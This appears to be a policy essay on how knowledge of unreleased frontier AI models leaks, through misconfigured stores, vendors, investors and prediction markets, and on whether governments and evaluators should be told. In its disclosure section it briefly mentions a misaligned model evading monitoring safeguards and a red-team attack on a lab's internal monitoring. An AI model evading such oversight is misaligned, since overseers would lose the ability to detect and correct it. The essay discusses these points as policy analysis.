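| Pitch documents | A 2023 Anthropic fundraising deck that described a future model | Unknown | A document that reporters obtained |
| Misconfigured systems | A draft announcement of Claude Mythos, March 2026 | Developer | Documented |
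| Vendors | Outsiders' reported use of Mythos through a contractor, April 2026 | Contractor | Unnamed source, screenshots |
| Staff who change employer | xAI's 2025 lawsuit over secrets about its Grok chatbot | Former employee | Allegation |
| Hints by investors | Musk's talk of a coming OpenAI breakthrough, 2017 | Donor and board member | Court documents |
| Trading | An OpenAI employee's use of company secrets on prediction markets | Developer | Documented |

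Only the contractor clearly belongs to the informed group. Musk is hard to classify because he both funded OpenAI and sat on its board. The people who described the Strawberry demonstrations to Reuters in 2024 may have been outsiders, but Reuters didn't say.

Lawsuits are an eighth route, though a slow one. Brockman's message about showing "dv3" to a possible investor took more than three years to become public.

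Job changes by staff probably matter most for leaks of training methods. California, where most of the leading US labs are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. Trade-secret law forbids engineers to take files or use secrets at their next job, but a new employer can still benefit from an engineer who knows which ideas failed. If 20 people understand a training recipe and each has a 10% chance per year of joining a rival, the chance that at least one does so within six months is nearly two-thirds. However, each may know only part of the recipe, and their knowledge becomes more outdated every month.

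Investors can hint at what they have seen without breaking an NDA in any way that a court could prove. A venture capitalist who has watched a model rebuild an accounting program might advise a startup to drop its accounting product and refuse to explain why, and the founders could guess the reason. There appears to be no documented case of such a hint exposing a frontier model, but hints leave so little evidence that the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

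### Claude Mythos, from internal use to general release

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 26 March | Fortune reports the draft announcement, and Anthropic confirms that the model exists | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives about 50 organisations access | 42 |
| 21 April | Bloomberg reports unauthorised use since the day of the announcement | 56 |
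| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations | 98 |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a model of the same class | 105 |

Mythos stayed out of the news for only a month. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post in a data store that anyone could search. The company's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. A University of Cambridge researcher who examined the store for Fortune found close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the store to the public after Fortune contacted the company.

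The draft said Anthropic had finished training the model, which belonged to a new tier above Opus and would be expensive to run. It claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and a large lead over every other model in cybersecurity. Anthropic then told Fortune that a small group of early-access customers was already testing the model. These customers knew about Mythos before the public did, but there is no sign that any of them leaked it.

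The same store contained a plan for a private demonstration of unreleased Claude capabilities. Heads of large European companies were to try them during a two-day retreat at an 18th-century manor in England. Anthropic told Fortune that the retreat was one of a series of events it had held over the past year, but didn't mention the demonstration in the statement Nolan quoted. The guests were potential customers, so the plan suggests that Anthropic used unreleased capabilities to help sell its products, but it isn't evidence that investors saw any.

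Anthropic probably did not leak the draft on purpose, although a cynic might suspect it did, given that OpenAI's Altman later called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The store also held old banners and logos and a file whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, which a company planning a deliberate leak would hardly have included. Such a company could also have simply called a reporter.

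Shares in cybersecurity companies fell the next day. By 15:15 GMT, about 13 hours after Fortune published its story, CrowdStrike had lost 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6%, Netskope 6.3% and Tenable 8.3%, according to ShareCompare (2026). A $100 million short position opened the day before and split equally among the five would have gained about $6.2 million by then. An early-access customer could have made that trade, though securities law might have forbidden it.

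Traders didn't agree on what had leaked. The investment bank Berenberg expected only incremental advances and noted that Claude could already check code for security flaws. The broker XTB, in *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026), said the leak was about Claude Code Security, a tool for programmers. So the leak moved prices before investors had worked out what the model could do.

Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave selected organisations access for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 further organisations. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) noted that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also launch partners. No public evidence shows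 that either was an early-access customer in March, but if one had been, some of its staff would have known about a model that was about to move the company's share price.

### The vendor breach

A few people in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to The Next Web, the group belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

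According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken in an earlier breach of Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models.

A group had been using Anthropic's Mythos model without authorisation for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor. The access is therefore "reported from unnamed sources", although a live demonstration makes the report stronger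 than most.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that if a random Discord group could breach the model, China must already have done so. That doesn't follow, because the group had a contractor on the inside. China's intelligence services might have found one too, but the Discord case is little evidence that they did.

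### The last week before release

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join the programme once they met its security requirements. The public got Fable 5 a week later, so the newcomers had a head start of at most seven days on most of what the model could do. They kept an advantage in cybersecurity, because Fable 5 blocks high-risk requests in that field and usually passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8, as Nolan reported in June.

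The 2 June post gave little hint that a release was so close. Anthropic wrote that making Mythos-level capabilities generally available would need strong safeguards that it had "yet to develop". This may be consistent with releasing Fable 5, which withholds the most dangerous of those capabilities, but a customer or competitor who relied on the post would probably have expected a longer wait. Although the existence of Mythos had leaked in March, Anthropic seems to have kept Fable 5's release date secret until the release itself.

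After the model's public release, the US government could cut off access to it, but people would still know what it had done. Export controls in mid-June initially barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

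### Decks, announcements and bets

A pitch deck is easy to forward, and recipients may keep it for years. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a deck that Anthropic had prepared for its next funding round. The deck described a planned model, provisionally called "Claude-Next", that would be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day, and estimated that it would cost $1 billion over 18 months. Competitors learned Anthropic's goal and budget long before it had a model to show. Anyone from an employee to a fund that turned the deal down could have leaked the deck.

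An older Anthropic deck took much longer to come out. Dominguez (2026), in *Anthropic Raised $580M With No Product. Here Is the Deck*, offered paying subscribers ten slides from the company's 2022 fundraising. This is weak evidence, because the newsletter dates the deck to late 2022 but Anthropic had announced that funding round in April of that year. Dominguez writes that the deck emphasised safety, the team and a waiting list of 2,500 companies for a product that Anthropic hadn't built. Even if the deck is genuine, these details could hardly hurt the company four years later. A leaked deck can do serious harm during the funding round but usually does little after a few years.

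A developer that expects a leak can publish the news first, as OpenAI did with its confidential filing for a listing. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it", the company wrote, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). OpenAI chose the wording and the day, and no banker or lawyer could profit from tipping off a reporter. The same approach can work for the existence of a model, but it works badly for a training method, because publishing the method, unlike announcing a filing, would give competitors something they could build with.

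Trading can reveal a secret even if the trader tells nobody. In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay a fixed amount, often $1, if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a $1 contract suggests a probability of about 60%. OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information to trade on such markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company confirmed that its rules forbid this but didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

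Other bets look suspicious. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts on Polymarket bet $309,486, according to Ground News. Unusual Whales, which tracks financial trades, flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events, according to Ben's Bites in *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*. There is no public evidence that the fired employee placed any of them. Anyone who searches thousands of past bets will also find some that look informed but were only lucky. Still, if a few insiders push the price of "new model by Friday" from 20 to 60 cents, everyone watching the market can infer that a release by Friday is more likely.

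Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes some prediction markets seeking out people with inside information because their bets make prices more accurate. A developer should therefore name prediction markets in its NDAs, since a promise not to trade "securities" may not cover a bet on a launch date.

### Existence, capability and method

The existence of a model is the easiest thing to leak, because someone can reveal it in one sentence without understanding the model. Mythos's existence leaked after 30 days. Credible news of its capabilities took longer. The draft post made large claims, but outsiders had no detailed results until the system card came out on day 42, and most couldn't test a model of its class until day 105.

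Knowledge of how a model was trained leaks most slowly. None of the reports on the draft post or the Discord group describes how Anthropic trained Mythos. Users can't see a model's training method, although they could collect its answers for distillation. In its 2 June post, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to 12 months. OpenAI was quicker, and by November its GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Fable 5 on Anthropic's index. But OpenAI may have got there entirely through its own research, so the fact that a competitor caught up doesn't prove that a method leaked.

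News that a model exists can encourage competitors even if the method stays secret. This costs the developer less than losing the method, but it happens sooner and is much more likely. A developer should therefore estimate the cost of each kind of leak separately. For example, it might assume an 80% chance of losing $2 billion because the model's existence leaks, a 20% chance of losing $10 billion because its capabilities leak, and a 1% chance of losing $150 billion because its method leaks. The expected losses are then $1.6 billion, $2 billion and $1.5 billion.

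### A formula for the chance of a leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long large conspiracies could stay secret, in order to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. A simpler version of his formula is useful here. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak within t years is

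1 − exp(−Npt)

If N people know about a model for t years, and each has a probability p of leaking it per year, the expected number of leaks is Npt. For 50 people, half a year and a p of 1%, the expected number is 50 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance of at least one leak is 22%.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in half a year, simpler formula | Same, Grimes's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
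| 50 | 22% | 18% |
| 200 | 63% | 35% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 39% |

The columns differ because Grimes uses the chance that anyone in the group leaks within a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, as the yearly leak rate. This caps the rate at one leak a year, however large the group is. The simpler formula has no cap, which seems more realistic, since 10,000 people could easily leak a secret several times a year.

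The formula can be used to calculate how many people the developer can tell. In the earlier example, a demonstration was worthwhile if the chance of a leak was below 30%. With p at 1% and release half a year away, the developer could show the model to 71 people. If release is three months away, the limit rises to 142. A company that could raise most of its money after the release broke even at a leak chance of only 5%, so it should show the model to no more than ten people if release is half a year away.

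These limits are on the number of people, not firms. The earlier assumption that each firm has a 3% chance of leaking corresponds to about six people per firm knowing about the model for half a year. A fund that brings 20 colleagues to the demonstration adds more than three times as much risk as one that brings six.

The informed group usually grows over time. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error in how his original formula handled groups that change in size. In the simpler version, the developer can add up person-years, the number of people multiplied by the time each has known. Telling 100 people at once and keeping the secret for six months gives 50 person-years and a 39% chance of a leak. Telling ten people at once and the other 90 after three months gives 27.5 person-years and a 24% chance. The developer should therefore show the model to the lead investor early and to the other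 investors shortly before the round closes.

### Where the formula fails

The biggest problem is that nobody knows p, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year. Grimes estimated it from three exposed secrets: the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study, in which US officials left men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. His estimates run from about 0.0004% to 0.0245% a year, so a p of 1% is roughly 40 times his highest figure. At his highest figure, a secret known to 200 people would have a 2.4% chance of leaking within half a year.

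But Grimes wanted low estimates, to favour the conspiracies he was testing, and he counted far too many people as knowing the secret. For the surveillance programme he used 30,000, the entire staff of the National Security Agency. If only 300 had known, the same method would have given an estimate about 100 times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticises these group sizes and argues that the three cases are too different to support a general estimate.

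The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak and decides independently. But 30 people at one fund share lunches and group chats, and a chip maker that has kept customers' plans secret for decades may be much safer than average. Grimes restates the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* and calls the process "memoryless", meaning that a leak is as likely in one week as in any other. But people are probably most tempted to talk about a demonstration in the first few days, when it is exciting, and again just before launch, when reporters start calling.

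Some leaks hardly depend on how many people know. The Mythos draft leaked because of a software setting, and would have leaked even if Anthropic had never shown the model to a customer. A developer can account for such accidents by adding a fixed rate to its estimate of leak risk. With one accident every five years on average, the chance of a leak over half a year rises from 5% to 14% when ten people know, but only from 63% to 67% when 200 do. Checking the company's publishing software therefore reduces the risk most when few people know.

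A leak also has little effect unless people believe it. Hagen points out that an AT&T technician and two NSA employees described parts of the surveillance programme before Snowden did, but few people took notice until Snowden produced proof. Rumours about AI models are common, so an investor's unsupported remark at a party may do no harm. The Mythos leak was different because the developer confirmed the main claim the same day.

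A developer needs to know how much a demonstration adds to the existing risk of a leak. Suppose 1,000 employees know about a model and each has a 0.2% chance per year of leaking it. The chance of a leak within half a year is then 63%. Showing the model to 50 outsiders, each with a 1% chance per year of leaking it, raises this to 71%. The outsiders alone would have a 22% chance of leaking it in that time, but the demonstration adds only eight percentage points because an employee may well leak it anyway. This makes it easier to justify demonstrating what a model can do. The argument doesn't help justify disclosing methods, which a developer may have restricted to 20 employees, because the existing risk of a leak is much lower.

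### Leaks before mergers

Mergers are a useful comparison because bankers, lawyers and executives must keep them secret for months. H/Advisors Abernathy (2025), a communications firm, found that in 2024, 31% of North American deals worth $1 billion or more leaked before they were announced, including over 60% of the largest. H/Advisors Abernathy (2026) reports that half of technology deals leaked in 2025. Leaks came an average of 72 days before the announcement, 20 days earlier than in 2024.

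SS&C Intralinks, which sells software for sharing confidential documents, puts the rate much lower. Its study with Bayes Business School covered more than 15,000 acquisitions of all sizes and found that 9.5% of deals worldwide leaked in 2024, the highest rate in 16 years. The method probably explains part of the difference. As SS&C Intralinks (2019) explains, the study looks for unusual trading in the target company's shares before the announcement, which doesn't prove that any particular deal leaked. It would miss a leak that reached a reporter but didn't affect the share price, and could count a trader's lucky guess as a leak.

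These rates imply a value for p if we guess that 100 people know about a typical deal for half a year.

| Deals | Share that leaked | Implied chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2024 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| North American, at least $1 billion, 2024 | 31% | 0.7% |
| Technology, 2025 | 50% | 1.4% |
| The largest North American deals, 2024 | over 60% | over 1.8% |

So 1% is a reasonable starting point for p, the chance that any one person leaks, though it is somewhat pessimistic for an ordinary deal. People who know about the largest deals may be no more likely to leak. If 500 people know about such a deal instead of 100, a 60% leak rate implies that p is under 0.4%.

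Project Glasswing gives another rough check. If 2,000 people at the partners had access for the nine weeks between the announcement and the release of Fable 5, that makes about 345 person-years. With one known breach, the rate is about 0.3% per person per year. This estimate relies on a single case and on a guess that Lindner's "thousands" meant 2,000.

Leaks may be less likely at a private AI developer than in a merger. People who learn of a takeover can buy the target's shares and expect a quick profit, while shares in a private AI company are hard to buy. Anthropic's shares became easier to buy in November, when they began trading. Some merger leaks are also deliberate attempts to attract rival bidders, but these seem to achieve little. SS&C Intralinks' *M&A Deal Leaks as a Negotiating Tactic* found rival bids in 5.7% of leaked deals and 5.1% of the others. A developer that leaked its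 own demonstration to make investors compete could expect at most a small benefit, and would also be revealing the capability to its competitors.

### Leaks through shared investors

A leak to a competitor may never reach the press. Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015), in *Exposed*, looked for signs of such leaks among startups that made devices for minimally invasive surgery. They examined every relationship between these startups and their venture investors over 22 years, and counted how many competitors shared an investor with each startup. Startups that shared investors with many competitors were significantly less innovative, as measured by new products and patents, than those that shared investors with none.

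Pahnke and colleagues argue that an investor who backs several competitors passes ideas from the less promising ones to the one most likely to win. Venture investors have a motive to do this because they earn most of their profits from a few big successes. They also have the opportunity, because startups share plans with them freely, usually without an NDA. The startup that took the investor's money first should be the most exposed, since the investor has had the longest to learn from it and can pass that knowledge to companies it funds later. The venture capitalists interviewed for the study all said that some firms back competitors but that their own did not.

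However, Pahnke and colleagues inferred leaking from the results without observing it, and other explanations could fit. An investor with three competing startups has less time for each, and may stop helping the ones that fall behind. Weaker startups may also have had less choice of investors and accepted ones with conflicts. According to a University of Washington summary, leakage was worst where the investor was far away or less committed to the startup, which gives the leaking theory some support. But such an investor might also be less useful.

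Well-known investors aren't necessarily less likely to leak. Battistini and Haemmig (2015) quote the conclusion that a reputation for past conduct partly restrains investors, while those with high status "may have no qualms about leaking information". A developer should therefore ask how a fund has treated competing companies and give less weight to its fame.

Frontier developers have more power over their investors than a small medical startup does. OpenAI could threaten to cut investors off from confidential information if they took influential stakes in competitors, and few would want to lose that access. But the same funds often own shares in several frontier labs, and only a few competitors could use what the funds learn. The study supports caution about sharing methods and plans with such funds, but it can't be used to set a percentage for the break-even calculation.

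### Secrets that held

The known cases make leaking look more common than it is. If developers gave 40 private demonstrations in a year and four became public, outsiders would hear about only those four. Anyone who judged by the news would conclude that every demonstration leaks, though only 10% did. Grimes concedes that using only exposed secrets may have made his estimates of the probability of a leak too high. Hagen makes the same point more forcefully, arguing that nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed hidden.

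A few AI secrets are known to have lasted as long as they needed to. At least four guests from outside OpenAI saw GPT-4 at Gates's house in 2022, and no account of the evening seems to have appeared until Gates published his own about seven months later, after the model's release. Outsiders apparently didn't know the capability score of Anthropic's internal model of September 2026 until the company published it in December. Hagen notes that many secrets need to last only until they have served their purpose. For a model that comes out in two to four months, that is a short time.

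Developers could produce much better figures from their own records. A company that had held 60 private demonstrations without a leak could be 95% confident that the leak rate was below about 5%, provided the demonstrations were similar and independent. It should count only demonstrations of models that have since been released, because more recent ones may still leak. Even these records would miss cases where an investor quietly told a competitor. So the public record probably exaggerates how often demonstrations leak to the press but could easily understate how often they leak to rivals.

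## Whether governments, evaluators and the public should be told too

When a private demonstration stays secret, most of the outsiders who know about the model stand to make money from it. The main objection is that private knowledge of a lead attracts capital, which buys computing power, which extends the lead, while the officials, rivals and citizens who might object don't know this is happening. After a few rounds, one company could have far more power than anyone agreed to give it.

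### From a secret to a lead

The first step has the least evidence. Revenue growth alone may explain both Anthropic's valuation and its suppliers' commitments. Private knowledge probably matters more for a young lab with no revenue.

New capital can extend a developer's lead before any new chips arrive. A developer that raises money today may wait two years for a new data center, and by then most of its current lead may be gone. But it can also move chips from serving customers to research, and use the capital to make up for the lost sales. Suppose it has 500,000 chips and uses 200,000 for research and the rest for customers. Moving another 100,000 to research raises its research capacity by half within days and cuts its capacity to serve customers by a third.

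How much the lead grows depends on how much AI research can be automated. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case extra chips would greatly help a lab pull ahead. Six worried about concentrated power, including one who feared that the first company to automate AI research would keep its advantage permanently. But three doubted that any lab could keep a lead, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries. In one case, OpenAI overtook Fable 5 within about five months.

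The claim that nobody else knows is only partly true. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that major developers have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI, a federal testing center, evaluate models for national security risks before release. The public also learns of some unreleased models through leaks or from the developers. But outsiders rarely find out what a developer has told its investors. The cycle is therefore plausible but unproven, and it would become more dangerous as AI did more of the research.

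### Are investors a check?

Defenders of selective disclosure can reply that investors and suppliers are a check on developers. They have billions at stake, can ask hard questions, and would rather hear about a dangerous model before paying for it. This argument holds for dangers that would hurt the company. For example, any investor would want to know whether a model might provoke another ban like the one in June 2026.

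Telling only investors works badly when other people would bear the harm. Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of a developer's shares. Using a new model widely for internal research would raise the shares' value by half, but it would also carry a 1% chance of a disaster that makes them worthless and costs the public $1 trillion. The fund's expected gain is about $4.9 billion, and the public's expected loss is $10 billion. A fund that knew all this and cared only about money would still want the developer to go ahead.

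An investor who objected could refuse to join the next funding round, but an NDA would usually stop them from publicly explaining why. The SEC's whistleblower rule covers possible securities violations, and showing investors a dangerous model without misleading them isn't one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) stops developers from using contracts to silence certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it gives investors no such protection. Anyone may report a "critical safety incident" to the state, such as a death after a developer loses control of its model, but a demonstration is unlikely to reveal one.

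### What researchers expected

Field and colleagues also asked whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, ten expected labs to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers. Some thought it would depend on the company, and others thought labs might sell weaker versions and keep the full ones.

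These numbers are rough. Even in a random sample, 10 out of 20 would fit any true share from about 27% to 73%, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers invited 182 people and found some of the 25 who agreed through personal connections. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Participants generally took "internal" to mean kept from sale, not necessarily hidden from the government. The paper's abstract reports a higher count: 17 of 25 expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments, presumably because that is a looser prediction.

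The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned scarce computing power, which a lab can use for its own research or for customers, and six mentioned security. Participants also named several pressures towards openness. The last column of the table is an inference about how private demonstrations would affect each of these pressures.

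| Pressure towards release | Interviews | Effect of private demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Labs need revenue and investment | 10 | Weaker, if investors will pay for what they see in private |
| Governments may step in | 7 | Little change, unless officials hear about the model too |
| Some companies have an open culture or depend on selling access | 6 | Little change |
| Customers can find valuable uses that a lab can't | 4 | Little change |
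| Secrets get out anyway | 3 | Stronger, because more people know |

The first row matters most. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that people overestimate the chance that models will stay secret, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show growing revenue to raise it. A lab that can raise the $20 billion by showing investors a model in private has less need to release it. Private demonstrations could weaken the strongest pressure towards openness that the researchers named, but they can't remove it, because investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars eventually want sales.

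### What developers could disclose about internal models

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose four categories of questions for developers to answer. They focus on models used for sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models. These include models that customers can also use, so the questions cover more than unreleased capability.

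| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Differences from public models, benchmark scores, share of internal computing they use | Outsiders can follow the pace of progress | Reveals strategy and may make rivals speed up | Publish rough figures or publish late; give details under an NDA |
| Usage | Tasks, time spent working unsupervised, share of training changes that an expert reviews | Shows how much damage an accident could do | Reveals how the lab works; may attract criticism | Publish summaries; give details to trusted evaluators |
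| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of misalignment tests | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, evade the safeguards | Send sensitive details through secure channels |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, how staff report problems | Shows how few people control a powerful model | Embarrassment; a lab may avoid examining itself closely | Let outsiders review the details in confidence |

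Most of the remedies involve publishing a summary and giving the details to a regulator or evaluator. Charnock and colleagues concede that this can't protect a developer from a regulator that dislikes what it reads, but they think finding weaknesses early is worth the discomfort. They mention METR researcher David Rein, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

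Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues pick four priority questions for developers unwilling to answer everything: which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. An investor pitch mostly covers the difference in abilities, so sending pitch materials to a regulator would leave most of these questions unanswered.

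Outsiders may also be unable to verify developers' answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their statements create a written record. That seems too optimistic during a funding round, when a developer would profit from making its model sound stronger and safer than it is.

### What existing rules require

Four of the arrangements in the table below are wholly or partly voluntary, including the private demonstration in the first row, which is listed for comparison.

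| Arrangement | Does it reach unreleased models? | Who reads the report? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private demonstration | Yes | Chosen investors and suppliers | Usually before they pay |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, when a large developer uses them internally | State emergency officials who need to know | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, for internal use | A new state office | Every quarter |
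| EU code of practice | Partly | The EU's AI Office | Around release; 2 to 15 days for serious incidents |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Yes, if the developer volunteers and the model is advanced enough at cyber tasks | Federal officials | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Yes, during training | A committee of the company's own board | No deadline for finishing an audit |

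SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. If they arrive every 90 days, there is a one in three chance that one is due within a model's first 30 days of internal use. Mythos leaked after 30 days, so two times out of three, newspaper readers would hear about a model like it before the state received its next summary.

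The law also leaves out some developers and models. The duty to report on internal use applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. A lab like Safe Superintelligence, which had raised billions before selling anything, could build the world's strongest model without having to send the state such a summary. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, which would put them below the threshold. His figures may not be directly comparable, though, because the law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

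A demonstration could trigger a public report under SB 53. A developer must publish one when it "deploys" a new frontier model, which includes making the model available to a third party for use. Giving an investor a week of access might count. But the law exempts access given mainly to evaluate a model, and an investor deciding whether to buy shares could plausibly claim that purpose. A live session run by the developer's staff probably doesn't count.

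SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The wording doesn't limit the ban to public statements, so it should also apply in a pitch meeting. The ban doesn't cover claims unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as exaggerations of how good a model is at accounting.

New York's legislature aligned the RAISE Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office that receives the reports will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services and can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to the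 bill tracker PolicyRisk. Both states set a limit of 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. From 2028 the New York office will publish an anonymised annual report without sensitive information. That report could reveal a general trend but probably not which company was ahead.

The EU code calls for a description of how a developer has used a model, including in developing and testing other models. Developers normally write this description when they bring a model to the European market, so they may not write one for a model that never leaves the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies which details about internal use a developer must disclose.

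The White House accord covers more of a company's internal oversight but provides for little disclosure outside the company. Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers: controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. None of the four involves a report to the government. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements.

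The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The directors who read the audits generally owe their main duties to the company and its shareholders, so the accord may benefit investors more than the public.

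### A government framework that is itself secret

The June executive order comes closest to having developers tell the government first. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a developer may give federal officials access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that get early access for purposes such as protecting critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory licence or approval. Neither summary describes a rule that would stop a developer from showing an investor the model before approaching the government.

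The White House finished the detailed framework by August but wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It still hadn't published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The day before, 28 organisations had asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They included Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree about regulation.

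The coalition accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework. But it argued that sharing the framework with only the largest AI companies could entrench them, and that the government would gain the power to restrict the public's access to models without public oversight. So telling the government doesn't by itself solve the problem of concentrated power. A government that learns of a powerful model in secret could want it for intelligence work, which would give it a reason to keep quiet too.

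### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators may be better able to check what a developer tells investors. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like its employees'. The company compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

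In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Both arrangements are documented, at least by the companies themselves.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates evaluators' authority. A bank examiner works for a government agency and has legal powers, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. Redactions can remove much of the best evidence, as they did from METR's October report on Anthropic. If OpenAI asked for an eight-week delay and the evaluator agreed, a funding round could close before the report came out.

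As far as is publicly known, neither announcement gives evaluators a right to see investor presentations. Adding one would be useful, because METR's staff could compare a slide with the underlying test results in an afternoon, and no investor is likely to have that much access to the evidence.

### Report to a regulator whatever investors see

One possible rule would require a developer to tell a regulator or independent evaluator about any unreleased capability it shows to investors, lenders or compute suppliers. On the day of the demonstration, the developer would send the same slides, recordings and scores, along with the model's exact version and a list of who attended. It wouldn't need permission to hold the demonstration.

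Two existing rules are partial precedents for wider disclosure. Regulation FD requires listed companies to publish what they tell certain investors, unless those investors promise to keep it confidential. PolicyRisk notes that a developer in New York may follow an approved federal reporting standard if it sends the state office the same reports at the same time.

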